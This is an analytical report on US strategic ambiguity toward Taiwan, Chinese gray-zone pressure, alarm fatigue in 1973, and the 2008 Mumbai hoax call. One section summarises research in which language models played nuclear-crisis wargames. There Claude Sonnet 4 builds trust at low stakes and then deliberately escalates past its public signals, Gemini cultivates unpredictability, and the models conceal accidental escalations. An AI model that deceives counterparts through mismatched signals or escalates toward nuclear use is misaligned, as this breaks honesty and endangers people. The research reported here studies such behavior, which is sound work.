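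Trump then told Fox News (2026) that nothing had changed, but also that he was not looking to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. In the same interview he warned Taiwan against declaring independence in the belief that the United States was behind it, according to the Kyiv Post's *Trump Signals Major Shift on Taiwan After China Summit*. Beijing hears such a warning too, so a remark that lowers *p* for Taipei also lowers it for Beijing, unless the speaker says that the two cases differ.

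Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) argued that ambiguity deters only if the resolve behind it is credible. By July, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) described an "unstrategic ambiguity". Sim's *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (2026), however, reported that the diplomat Michael DeSombre had confirmed in June that the long-standing policy was still in place. On 25 September, the day after Xi visited the White House, the US ambassador to China, David Perdue, said that the position had "absolutely not" changed. A Taiwanese column that quotes him, 楊's *楊宏基觀點》沒賣台也不挺台 美國繼續玩「戰略模糊」搏取最大利益* (2026), interprets this as Washington keeping its options open and refusing to let either side constrain it.

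### Flights, ships and a line that disappeared

China has not attacked Taiwan under any version of the American policy, but it has greatly increased its military activity around the island in steps that each fall well short of an attack.

The best-known measure is flights into Taiwan's air defense identification zone, where Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves. The zone extends far beyond Taiwan's airspace, which ends 12 nautical miles from the coast, so a Chinese jet can enter it without violating anyone's territory. Taiwan's defense ministry counted about 380 entries in 2020, 960 in 2021, 1,700 in 2022, a similar number in 2023 and more than 3,000 in 2024. *China's Escalating Gray Zone Campaign* (2025), a US Army intelligence paper from TRADOC G-2, called the 2024 increase dramatic. The count rose again in 2025.

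It has since fallen. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) gives monthly figures for all Chinese military flights around the island, inside the zone or not, which total 2,558 from January to November 2026. November was the busiest of those months with 294 flights, but that was still 27% below November 2025. The number also follows the political calendar. Flights averaged four a day in the week of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and Taiwan counted none on 28 November, when it held local elections. A campaign of small steps evidently does not have to grow every year, and Beijing can increase or reduce the flights.

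The lasting change is that Chinese aircraft now regularly cross the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait that dates from the 1950s. They rarely crossed it before August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei and China responded with missile launches and exercises on all sides of the island. The crossings continued after the exercises ended. Connell counted 137 in November 2026, on 15 of the month's 30 days. Sacks (2026) points out in *Paint it black* that the line had kept the two sides apart and made incidents less likely, so losing it has made the strait more dangerous.

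China has also held large named exercises. In April 2025, it rehearsed a blockade and strikes in an exercise called Strait Thunder. In late December, during Justice Mission, it fired live rockets towards the island, and Taiwan counted 130 aircraft in a single day. From January to November 2026, the busiest day was 2 November, with 49 aircraft. China announced no named exercise that month, but it flew four joint combat patrols, and Taiwan's defense minister said a Chinese carrier group had practised keeping other forces out of the western Pacific.

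Connell counted 72 Chinese coast guard incursions in 2026 through the end of November. Two of the November incursions were law-enforcement patrols off Taiwan's east coast, which faces away from China. In January 2026, a military drone entered Taiwan's territorial airspace for the first time, which Sacks regards as the most provocative step so far.

### What each step drew, and what watching costs

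The United States has mostly replied with statements and symbolic moves. At the end of August 2022, the US Navy sent two cruisers through the Taiwan Strait. When the Justice Mission exercise began, Trump said he was not worried because China had been holding naval exercises in the area for 20 years. In November 2026, no allied warship passed through the strait, and Washington did not notify Congress of any arms sale to Taiwan.

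Taiwan has to watch every approach, since any one of them could be an attack. In October 2020 its defense minister told parliament that scrambling jets had cost almost $900 million that year, close to 9% of the military budget. The following spring Taiwan said it would no longer send up fighters every time and would track many of the intruders with ground-based missile units instead. *共軍30機「環台」侵擾 2無人機「穿梭」台日間水道* (吳, 2026) reports that Taiwan used planes, ships and shore-based missiles when 30 Chinese aircraft came on 12 November 2026. On the same day Japan sent up expensive crewed fighters in response to a cheap unmanned aircraft, presumed to be Chinese, that passed between Taiwan and the nearest Japanese island.

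Sacks describes funds diverted to fuel and maintenance, but also tired personnel and forces less ready for an actual war. He thinks China keeps up the pressure partly because it can see these effects. Taiwan has promised not to fire the first shot, so the pilots it sends up can do little more than observe.

### Beijing's account

China's government denies that any of this is encroachment. It considers Taiwan part of China, so it says Chinese aircraft and coast guard ships are patrolling their own territory. Its foreign ministry said in September 2020 that no median line exists. The government describes the large exercises as warnings to Taiwanese separatists and the foreigners who support them. According to China Focus' *Interview with James Siebens on Taiwan and China’s Strategy*, China generally presents its shows of force as defensive replies to provocation.

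The timing partly supports this. The exercises of August 2022 followed Pelosi's visit, and Justice Mission followed an unusually large American arms package. But provocation can't easily explain flights on 29 of the 30 days of November 2026. Beijing also has an unstated line. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows "non-peaceful means" if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted", and leaves Beijing to decide when that is. To Beijing, Taiwan and the United States look like the side using salami tactics, with each arms sale and official visit going a little further than the last.

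### Doubt about a distant line

Uncertainty about American intentions has not made China cautious about small steps, as it should have if uncertainty defeated salami tactics. The table uses invented numbers to give a simplified reason. It scores Chinese moves from 0 to 100 by severity and compares a stated line at 60 with an unstated one equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The last column adds a 40% chance that the United States would stay out whatever happened.

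| Chinese move | Severity | Chance of a US military response, line stated at 60 | Line unstated, 40 to 80 | Line unstated, and the US may stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight across the median line | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning back a cargo ship | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seizing a small outlying island | 50 | 0 | 25% | 15% |
| Blockade | 70 | 100% | 75% | 45% |
| Invasion | 100 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

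Hiding the line affects only moves between 40 and 80. It protects the outlying island somewhat but weakens protection against a blockade. It does not deter flights, because nobody believes that the United States would go to war over one, and an adversary using salami tactics only has to stay below the lowest line that anyone finds plausible. Sacks similarly complains that Beijing believes it knows exactly where the red lines are. The ambiguity is mostly about whether the United States would fight over an invasion, rather than where its tolerance of small steps ends.

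Washington could instead hide a limit on the running total. If each small step scored 1, the first step past a total of 40 would carry a 2.5% chance of war, which might well deter it. But the United States would then have to go to war over whichever small step passed the limit, and a president seems unlikely to do that.

Stating the line would not prevent pressure below it either. The promise Haass and Sacks proposed covers the use of force, so flights and patrols would remain outside it. The United States has a defense treaty with the Philippines, yet Chinese ships have rammed Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. CNAS (2023) lists ramming, blinding lasers and locking on with targeting radar among methods used in that sea that were not yet common against Taiwan. This difference is weak evidence that ambiguity may discourage moderately severe steps, because the Philippine dispute is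 about reefs and fishing grounds, while dangerous maneuvers near Taiwan could start a much bigger war.

### A threat partly out of the defender's control

Schelling described another kind of uncertainty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never deliberately start a ruinous war over a small provocation can still take steps that might lead to one, such as sending ships into crowded waters or putting its forces on alert. The other side has to fear an accident, a misread order or a panicky officer, even if it is sure the government does not want to fight.

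A defender that makes Schelling's threat does not fully control what will happen, unlike one with a concealed threshold. This lack of control also distinguishes the threat from a randomly drawn threshold. A program acts on whatever threshold is drawn, but a president who drew a low one could look at the result and back out. Schelling's threat remains credible because nobody can back out by the time things go wrong.

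Even the smallest step carries this danger, unlike the danger of crossing a distant line whose position is uncertain. If each flight near Taiwan had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collision or a shooting, the chance of at least one over the 2,558 flights of January to November 2026 would be about 23%. If one in a hundred of these accidents led to war, the chance of war from those flights would be roughly 1 in 400. The chance from any single flight would be one in a million, which would hardly deter anyone.

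Accidents do not automatically lead to war. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew of 24 for eleven days, but the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy.

Both sides are also exposed to the danger, and either can create it. China makes an accident more likely by sending aircraft across the median line every few days, while Taiwan tries to reduce the risk by promising not to shoot first. Sacks argues that Beijing is exploiting a greater tolerance for risk. If so, the side taking the small steps is using Schelling's threat, and the threat restrains the defender.

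### Alarms that lose their force

Repeated small steps can also make a defender slower to react to a large one. Suppose a defender loses 10 units by mobilizing and 200 if it is attacked by surprise. By Nesse's rule, it should mobilize whenever the chance of attack is above 5%. If one of the last ten build-ups on its border led to an attack, the defender puts the chance at 10% and mobilizes. After eleven more build-ups without an attack, its estimate falls to one in 21, just under 5%, and it does not mobilize for the next. The adversary can therefore hold eleven exercises and use the twelfth as cover for an attack.

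The defender calculates correctly but treats the build-ups as a fair sample, even though the adversary chose to stage them. Each exercise also uses up the defender's money and patience. If the cost of mobilizing rises from 10 to 20, the defender waits until the chance of an attack reaches 10%.

Israel's experience in 1973 is the standard example. That spring, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war. Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli source close to Egyptian President Anwar Sadat, warned of a May attack. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, began costly war preparations, code-named Blue-White, which lasted until August. No attack came, and Zeira appeared to have been right.

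In early October Egypt massed troops on the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, while Syria built up its forces in the north. Zeira again judged war unlikely. Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert on 5 October, but the reserves, who made up most of Israel's strength, were not called up. Marwan warned that night that war would begin the next day. The prime minister, Golda Meir, approved a large call-up in the morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, before most reservists could reach the front.

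Historians disagree about how much the spring alarm explains Israel's response in the autumn. In some accounts, Israel mobilized its reserves at great expense in the spring and then hesitated to spend the money again. Other historians point out that Blue-White consisted largely of faster arms purchases, new units and readier equipment, with few reservists called up, so Israel had less expense to regret. It is also unclear whether the spring alarm was false. Sadat may have been bluffing, or he may have meant to attack and then postponed. If he postponed, the warning was correct and Israel drew the wrong lesson from it.

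There are rival explanations, too. Israeli intelligence firmly believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to reach deep into Israel. *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), by the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, puts much of the blame on Zeira, who let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were operating and had picked up nothing. Meir also feared that the world would blame Israel for starting the war if it acted first. The quiet summer probably made Zeira's position stronger, but few historians would call it the only cause.

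Taiwan faces the same problem, with far more alarms. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, has warned that China is very close to being able to hide preparations for an attack behind its daily exercises. Trump's remark about 20 years of naval drills suggests that the alarms have already become less effective. A defender can protect itself by watching for preparations that an exercise does not need. In January 2022, American officials took seriously the news that Russia had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine, because blood spoils and an army on exercise needs little of it.

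### Small replies to small steps

A great power that will not fight over a flight can still respond in a smaller way. In the earlier ten-slice example, the defender would lose 30 by retaliating, far more than the 10 a slice was worth. With a smaller response, it would lose only 2 and have an even chance of undoing the slice. That is worthwhile from the first slice, because it saves 5 on average.

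Sacks proposes several such replies. If Chinese ships enter Taiwan's territorial waters, Washington could sanction the companies that built them. If the pressure gets worse, it could send more missile launchers to the region or hold more exercises in Japan's southwestern islands. The aim is to answer each Chinese step in a way that makes an eventual invasion harder. CEPA suggests answering salami tactics in kind. In its example, three Baltic parliamentary committee chairs visited Taiwan together, which weakened a taboo that Beijing cares about.

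Maass, in *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, is doubtful about relying on punishment. He would instead make small steps harder to carry out, by criminalizing the methods and sharing intelligence about who is behind them. That suits sabotage and hidden proxies better than military aircraft, which China flies openly. The nearest equivalent for aircraft may be Sacks's suggestion that Taiwan watch them with cheap drones. China would then gain much less from wearing out Taiwan's pilots.

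Graded replies also have problems. China could answer each one with more pressure, and Sacks accepts a greater risk of escalation in the near term in exchange for deterrence later. Taipei might also provoke China to get the American support that followed. To prevent this, Sacks would have Washington keep the right not to respond when Taiwan had acted provocatively. But that brings back some of the ambiguity he wants to remove, since Beijing could hope that any given step would go unanswered.

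A schedule of replies also lets the adversary predict the consequences of each step, and a rich adversary may accept them. But mistakes do much less harm. If Washington mistakes a routine exercise for a new act of pressure, it may send missile launchers to Japan unnecessarily, but it can bring them home.

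## Language models learning each other's limits in a simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis, but they can't rerun the Taiwan dispute under a different American policy to see what Beijing would do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used a simulated crisis to study how players judge each other. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three models are now several generations old. GPT-5.2 never announced how far it would go, but its opponents inferred this from its actions, and it lost every open-ended game against another model.

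### The game

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two fictional states had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

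The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. They saw a description of each option but not the number Payne gave it for scoring.

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to positions before the crisis | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | 175 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
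| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers | 1,000 |

The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The models could see the opponent's last five turns, and the game kept a record of major betrayals for longer.

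The next table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Deadline games (won–lost) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

### How opponents learned GPT-5.2's limit

In a typical open-ended game, GPT-5.2 went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. It also made threats that it did not back up. Payne counted 241 conditional threats from GPT-5.2 and 34 from Claude. In one game, GPT-5.2 retreated from a nuclear threat to signalling, and three turns later Claude cited this as proof that its opponent lacked "true resolve". By then Claude had reached tactical nuclear strikes while GPT-5.2 was still signalling, and Claude won the game.

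Payne writes in his own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that opponents learned to trust GPT-5.2's passivity and escalated past the point where it would follow. The Volciani drew a similar conclusion about Rome from the fate of Saguntum.

The defeats alone do not show that the opponents learned anything. Since the higher option gains territory, a model that keeps choosing lower ones will lose ground to any more aggressive opponent, even one that ignores its past choices. The opponents' written reasoning before they moved is better evidence. Such reasoning can merely justify a choice the model would have made anyway, but Payne reduced this problem by having the models write their assessments and forecasts before choosing.

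GPT-5.2's restraint was a mistake against some opponents, but it worked well when the opponent also had a high threshold. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and little territory changed hands. When two copies of Claude played each other, they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7.

GPT-5.2 could also recognize an opponent that was exploiting it. It wrote that Claude was probably watching for hesitation and "interpreting restraint as weakness", and then stayed restrained. Payne suspects that the restraint came from its training, in which people rate a model's answers and tend to prefer peaceful ones, but he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. Better evidence about Claude's intentions did not help GPT-5.2, because it did not act on the evidence it had.

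### A limit that moved near the deadline

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of open-ended games, and its opponents were often unprepared.

In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini took this as another mismatch between what its opponent signalled and what it did, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay conventional. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. A random accident built into the game then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, as repeated military exercises can, but still predicted only a threat. Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. Leading by 3.98 points, it read GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an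 earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

Both opponents had learned how far GPT-5.2 would go while it still had time to recover, and they treated that limit as fixed. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". This fits Maass's inequality. Once a loss becomes final, the defender has more at stake, so a response that was not worthwhile earlier may become so. Both sides knew the deadline, so the opponents could have expected GPT-5.2's limit to change.

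It's harder to say how many of the six wins came from surprise. The rules made a late strike unusually attractive, because a strike on the last turn could win the game and leave the other side no turn to answer. A real government would have to deal with the aftermath. The deadline games also had more alarming scenarios, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the deadline. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another that defeat meant the end of their government.

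Chance is a less likely explanation for the contrast. If GPT-5.2's six wins were spread randomly across its twelve games against other models, all six would fall in the eight deadline games only about 3% of the time.

### Keeping promises until they matter

Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models. Payne found that Claude usually did what it signalled at low levels of escalation, but much more than it signalled at high ones.

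| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Did less than it signalled | Did more than it signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and then exploiting it. In one game Claude wrote that its opponents "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses", and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this error. An opponent that judged Claude by its behavior in small matters was therefore badly prepared for a major escalation. Any defender that uses small tests to probe a counterpart faces this problem, because a counterpart planning something bigger has good reason to pass them.

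The percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. The table sorts turns by the action Claude took, and when that action was one of the highest options, there was little or nothing higher to signal. Payne's overall figures also count a signal as matched if it was within 50 points of the action. If he used the same margin here, a signal could be wrong by several steps and still match among the closely spaced conventional options, while between 175 and 950 an error of one step would count as a mismatch.

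GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude repeatedly went further than it had signaled, but attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and does not seem to have considered that it might be deliberate.

### Accidents that looked like attacks

Each nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. The models were invited to consider telling the opponent, but none said that an escalation had been unintended. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

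Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. But blaming the opponent's intentions may often have been reasonable. If a player has accidents on 10 of 100 nuclear-level actions and deliberately exceeds its signal on 60 of the other 90, its opponent sees 70 escalations beyond the signal, and only one in seven is an accident. If the player never exceeds its signal on purpose, every escalation beyond it is an accident.

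A reputation for keeping its word would therefore protect a player from a false alarm, and Claude's play gave up that protection. Admitting the accident would not have easily fixed this. Claude wrote that its own accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and an opponent who suspected such thinking would have little reason to believe an apology.

### Gemini as a test of unpredictability

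Gemini was the hardest of the three to read. Its actions matched its signals on 50% of turns, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2. When they differed, Gemini did more than it had signalled about as often as it did less. Opponents rated its signals not credible 21% of the time, compared with 8% or 9% for the other two. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". It won four of its twelve games against other models.

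Some of this came from the instructions, which described the leader of one state as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated when explaining its own behavior. But all three models played that leader in some games, and Gemini cited unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, Claude on 14%, and GPT-5.2 on none.

Gemini's four wins in twelve games are very little evidence against unpredictability. A player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer about 19% of the time. Gemini split its six games with GPT-5.2 and did poorly overall because it lost five of six to Claude. Its forecasts of its opponents' actions missed by 149 points on average, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2. It may have lost games because it misjudged its opponents, whether or not they could predict it.

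The result is even less informative about randomized thresholds. With the best odds described earlier, a response becomes more likely as the attack gets larger. Gemini created a different kind of uncertainty because its actions only loosely matched its statements, and there is no reason to think its mix of actions was close to the best one. The simulation also had no third party trying to frame anyone, so it could not test whether an unpredictable defender is easier or harder to provoke.

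### Learning an opponent's rule in repeated games

Simpler games give much more data on how models respond to an opponent's record. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always gains more in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Payne cites his earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated versions of this game. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which proved disastrous among hostile players. These results are a precedent for GPT-5.2's trouble in the open-ended crises, though they come from older models and a simpler game.

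*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), by a team mostly from Columbia University, looks more closely at how a model works out an opponent's rule. The team used a small, 14-billion-parameter open-weight model, whose inner workings researchers can examine. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents. It was not told the opponent's rule and could see only the last ten rounds.

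In an example game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected from the eighth on. As it reasoned, its estimate that the opponent always cooperated rose before its likelihood of defecting did. Payne describes the same process in GPT-5.2's opponents, and in this setting researchers can follow it sentence by sentence.

Another opponent cooperated or defected at random. The model identified it correctly only about a quarter of the time but still played close to the best strategy, which was to defect. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Against a coin-flipping opponent, defecting brings 3 on average and cooperating brings 1.5. A random response restrains others only if bad behavior makes it more likely. This opponent was just as likely to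 defect against a player who had cooperated, so its unpredictability gave the model no reason to hold back.

The model did worst with opponents whose behavior depended on its own. One of these, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In almost half of the rounds against it, the model ended its reasoning by misidentifying the opponent, usually after identifying it correctly earlier. As defections by both sides filled the ten rounds the model could see, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. It therefore kept defecting against a player that would have returned to cooperation if the model had cooperated. Another opponent cooperated until the model defected once and then defected forever, so the model could not find that opponent's limit without permanently ending cooperation.

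Larger models may do better at this, but the mistake over tit-for-tat is not entirely due to a lack of ability, because ten rounds of mutual defection look the same under either rule.

### Later tests of escalation

According to the paper, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, although King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% as threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concession or withdrawal.

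Models escalated less in later simulations by other researchers. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, even when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's result. They also cannot rule out that models escalate because their training texts contain so much writing about coercion and deterrence.

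If goals are the explanation, GPT-5.2's losses are better evidence about restraint in a contest for territory than about restraint in general. A player that can choose its own aims may have no use for what it learns about an opponent's limit.

Leo Keay, who runs simulations of American nuclear strategy, also questions the King's College results, arguing in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that they offer limited insight into real escalation. His own simulations use more concrete scenarios and most often lead to stalemates, pauses and bargaining. But nuclear weapons tend to appear when a side is about to lose the conventional war, which resembles GPT-5.2's behavior near a deadline. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test the models, and would keep them out of military planning and policy unless there is an auditable case that they are safe to use.

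Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower question in the largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in less than 2%. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear choices by only 4.2 percentage points. That is much smaller than the change Payne saw under deadlines, but the benchmark's prompts had no final turn and no opponent about to win.

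The benchmark measures how steady a model's own limit is, but not whether it learns another model's limit, because models answer each question separately. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with full agreement on 72% of the prompts, so Gemini 3 Flash's erratic play in Payne's games may not be typical of Google's models.

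A model that answers the same question differently each time has something like a randomized threshold, but nobody chose the probabilities of its answers to deter an adversary. An adversary with access to the same model could ask it about a planned provocation several hundred times and estimate how often it would recommend a nuclear response.

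## The 2008 Mumbai attacks and provocation by a third party

Payne's simulated crises had only two sides. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, have come close to war several times because of militants, a third party whose ties to the Pakistani state are disputed.

On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen came ashore in Mumbai and attacked hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre. The siege lasted almost three days and killed 171 people (Reuters, *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call*, The Financial Express, 2008). The Washington Times (2008) reported that Indian authorities believed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a banned Pakistani militant group, had trained the gunmen in Pakistan. Before the siege ended, a phone call nearly caused a second crisis.

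### The call to President Zardari

Late on 28 November, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against the people behind the attacks. Zardari's staff were supposed to take down the number, consult the foreign ministry and ring back, but because of the tension they skipped these checks and put the call through. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn broke the story a week later.

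Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert, and fighters patrolled with live ammunition. A security official told reporters that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask about the threat, and he denied making it. The alarm lasted about 24 hours. A diplomat who knew of the calls told Reuters that Dawn's report was true, according to RFE/RL.

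This was a provoked false alarm in which Pakistan was the defender and India had not made the threat. The caller needed to forge very little because the massacre had already made an Indian attack plausible. One official told Dawn that war might not have been imminent but that Pakistan could not take chances. This caution was reasonable by Nesse's rule, since Pakistan would lose far less from a day of patrols than from a surprise attack. The patrols were still dangerous because India might have mistaken them for preparations for war.

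Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call had come from a verified number at India's foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that investigators had named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a smuggled phone with a British SIM card. He had first called Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. The Indian operator promised that the minister would call back, and officials began to verify the caller.

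The investigators concluded that the call from the Indian ministry was this check. If they were right, India's precaution produced the evidence that seemed to confirm the threat. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* also suggests that the ministry may have accidentally added to the confusion. However, the investigators were anonymous, and Pakistan's military spokesman did not believe their claim that Sheikh had also reached the army chief.

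The caller tried Rice's office too, but American security checks stopped him. Calling back on a known number would have taken a few minutes and exposed the hoax, however nervous Pakistan was. Pakistan later tightened its procedures for such calls.

### Was Pakistan innocent of the attacks?

India had not made the threat, but it is much less clear that Pakistan had no part in the attacks. In January 2009 the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, said that the gunmen must have had support from official agencies in Pakistan. Pakistan denied any state role, though in February it admitted that part of the planning had taken place in Pakistan. David Headley, an American who had scouted the targets, testified in Chicago in 2011 that an officer of Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the ISI, had paid and directed him.

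"Pakistan" may also be too broad a term for the counterpart. Indian officials believed that the civilian government was not involved and did not control the ISI. If they were right, an Indian strike would have answered a real attack by one part of the state and harmed another part that wanted better relations with India.

India did not strike Pakistan. Shivshankar Menon, then India's foreign secretary, first favored visible retaliation. He later wrote in *Choices* (2016) that an attack would have united Pakistanis behind their army and weakened the new civilian government.

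### How a costless message can start a spiral of fear

The hoax worked because Zardari's staff believed a lie. Baliga and Sjöström show in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) that a third party can also cause a conflict without deceiving anyone.

In their model, two leaders, A and B, simultaneously choose between a hawkish action, such as mobilizing troops, and a dovish one. A hawkish leader loses *c*, an amount the other leader does not know. Suppose that *c* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that a hawkish leader also gains 10 if the other is dovish, and that a dovish leader loses 60 if the other is hawkish.

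| Leader's own choice | Payoff if the other is dovish | Payoff if the other is hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 0 | −60 |
| Hawkish | 10 − *c* | −*c* |

If *p* is the probability that the other leader is hawkish, being hawkish is the better choice when

*c* < 10 + 50*p*.

A leader with a cost below 10 is always hawkish, and one with a cost above 60 is always dovish. Leaders in between want to match the other side. At a cost of 30, a leader turns hawkish once *p* is above 40%.

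The two leaders' actions are strategic complements, meaning that hawkishness by one makes hawkishness more attractive to the other. This happens when a leader loses more by being caught unprepared (60 here) than they gain by catching the other unprepared (10). If the gain were larger than the loss, the actions would be strategic substitutes, and hawkishness by one leader would make the other more inclined to back down. The game of chicken is an example, since each driver wants to keep going only if the other will swerve.

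With complements, fear makes some fairly peaceful leaders hawkish even without a third party. One leader in ten has a cost below 10, so *p* is at least 10%, and leaders with costs up to 15 turn hawkish in self-defense. That raises *p* to 15%, which makes leaders with costs up to 17.5 hawkish too. The spiral stops at a cost of 20, when each leader is hawkish 20% of the time and both are dovish 64% of the time.

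The third party is an extremist in A's country who knows A's cost and wants A to be hawkish and B dovish. Everyone knows what the extremist wants. The extremist can only make a public gesture, which changes nobody's payoffs.

The gesture makes B more hawkish, which the extremist dislikes, so it is worth making only if it also turns A from dovish to hawkish. B understands this, so on seeing the gesture, B expects A to be hawkish and becomes hawkish too unless B's cost is above 60. A now faces a 60% chance of a hawkish opponent, so A becomes hawkish at any cost up to 40, as B expected.

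| Situation | How often it arises | A hawkish | B hawkish | Both dovish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extremist | | 20% | 20% | 64% |
| Extremist makes the gesture | 18% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Extremist stays silent | 82% | 26% | 23% | 56% |
| Average with an extremist | | 40% | 30% | 46% |

The extremist makes the gesture only when A's cost is between about 22 and 40. B can therefore infer from silence that A is not one of these moderates, who would have stayed dovish if left alone. This makes A more likely to be a hawk, so the two leaders are more hostile even when nobody provokes them. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story.

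The extremist's presence makes both leaders worse off. If A has a cost of 30 and there is no extremist, A stays dovish and loses 12 on average. After a provocation, A turns hawkish and loses 26, because staying dovish would mean losing 36. Even the most hawkish version of A does worse, because every leader would rather face a dovish opponent.

Exposing the provocateur does not help here, because everyone already knows who made the gesture and why. Checking the evidence more carefully does not help either, because the gesture is accurate evidence that A is about to turn hawkish.

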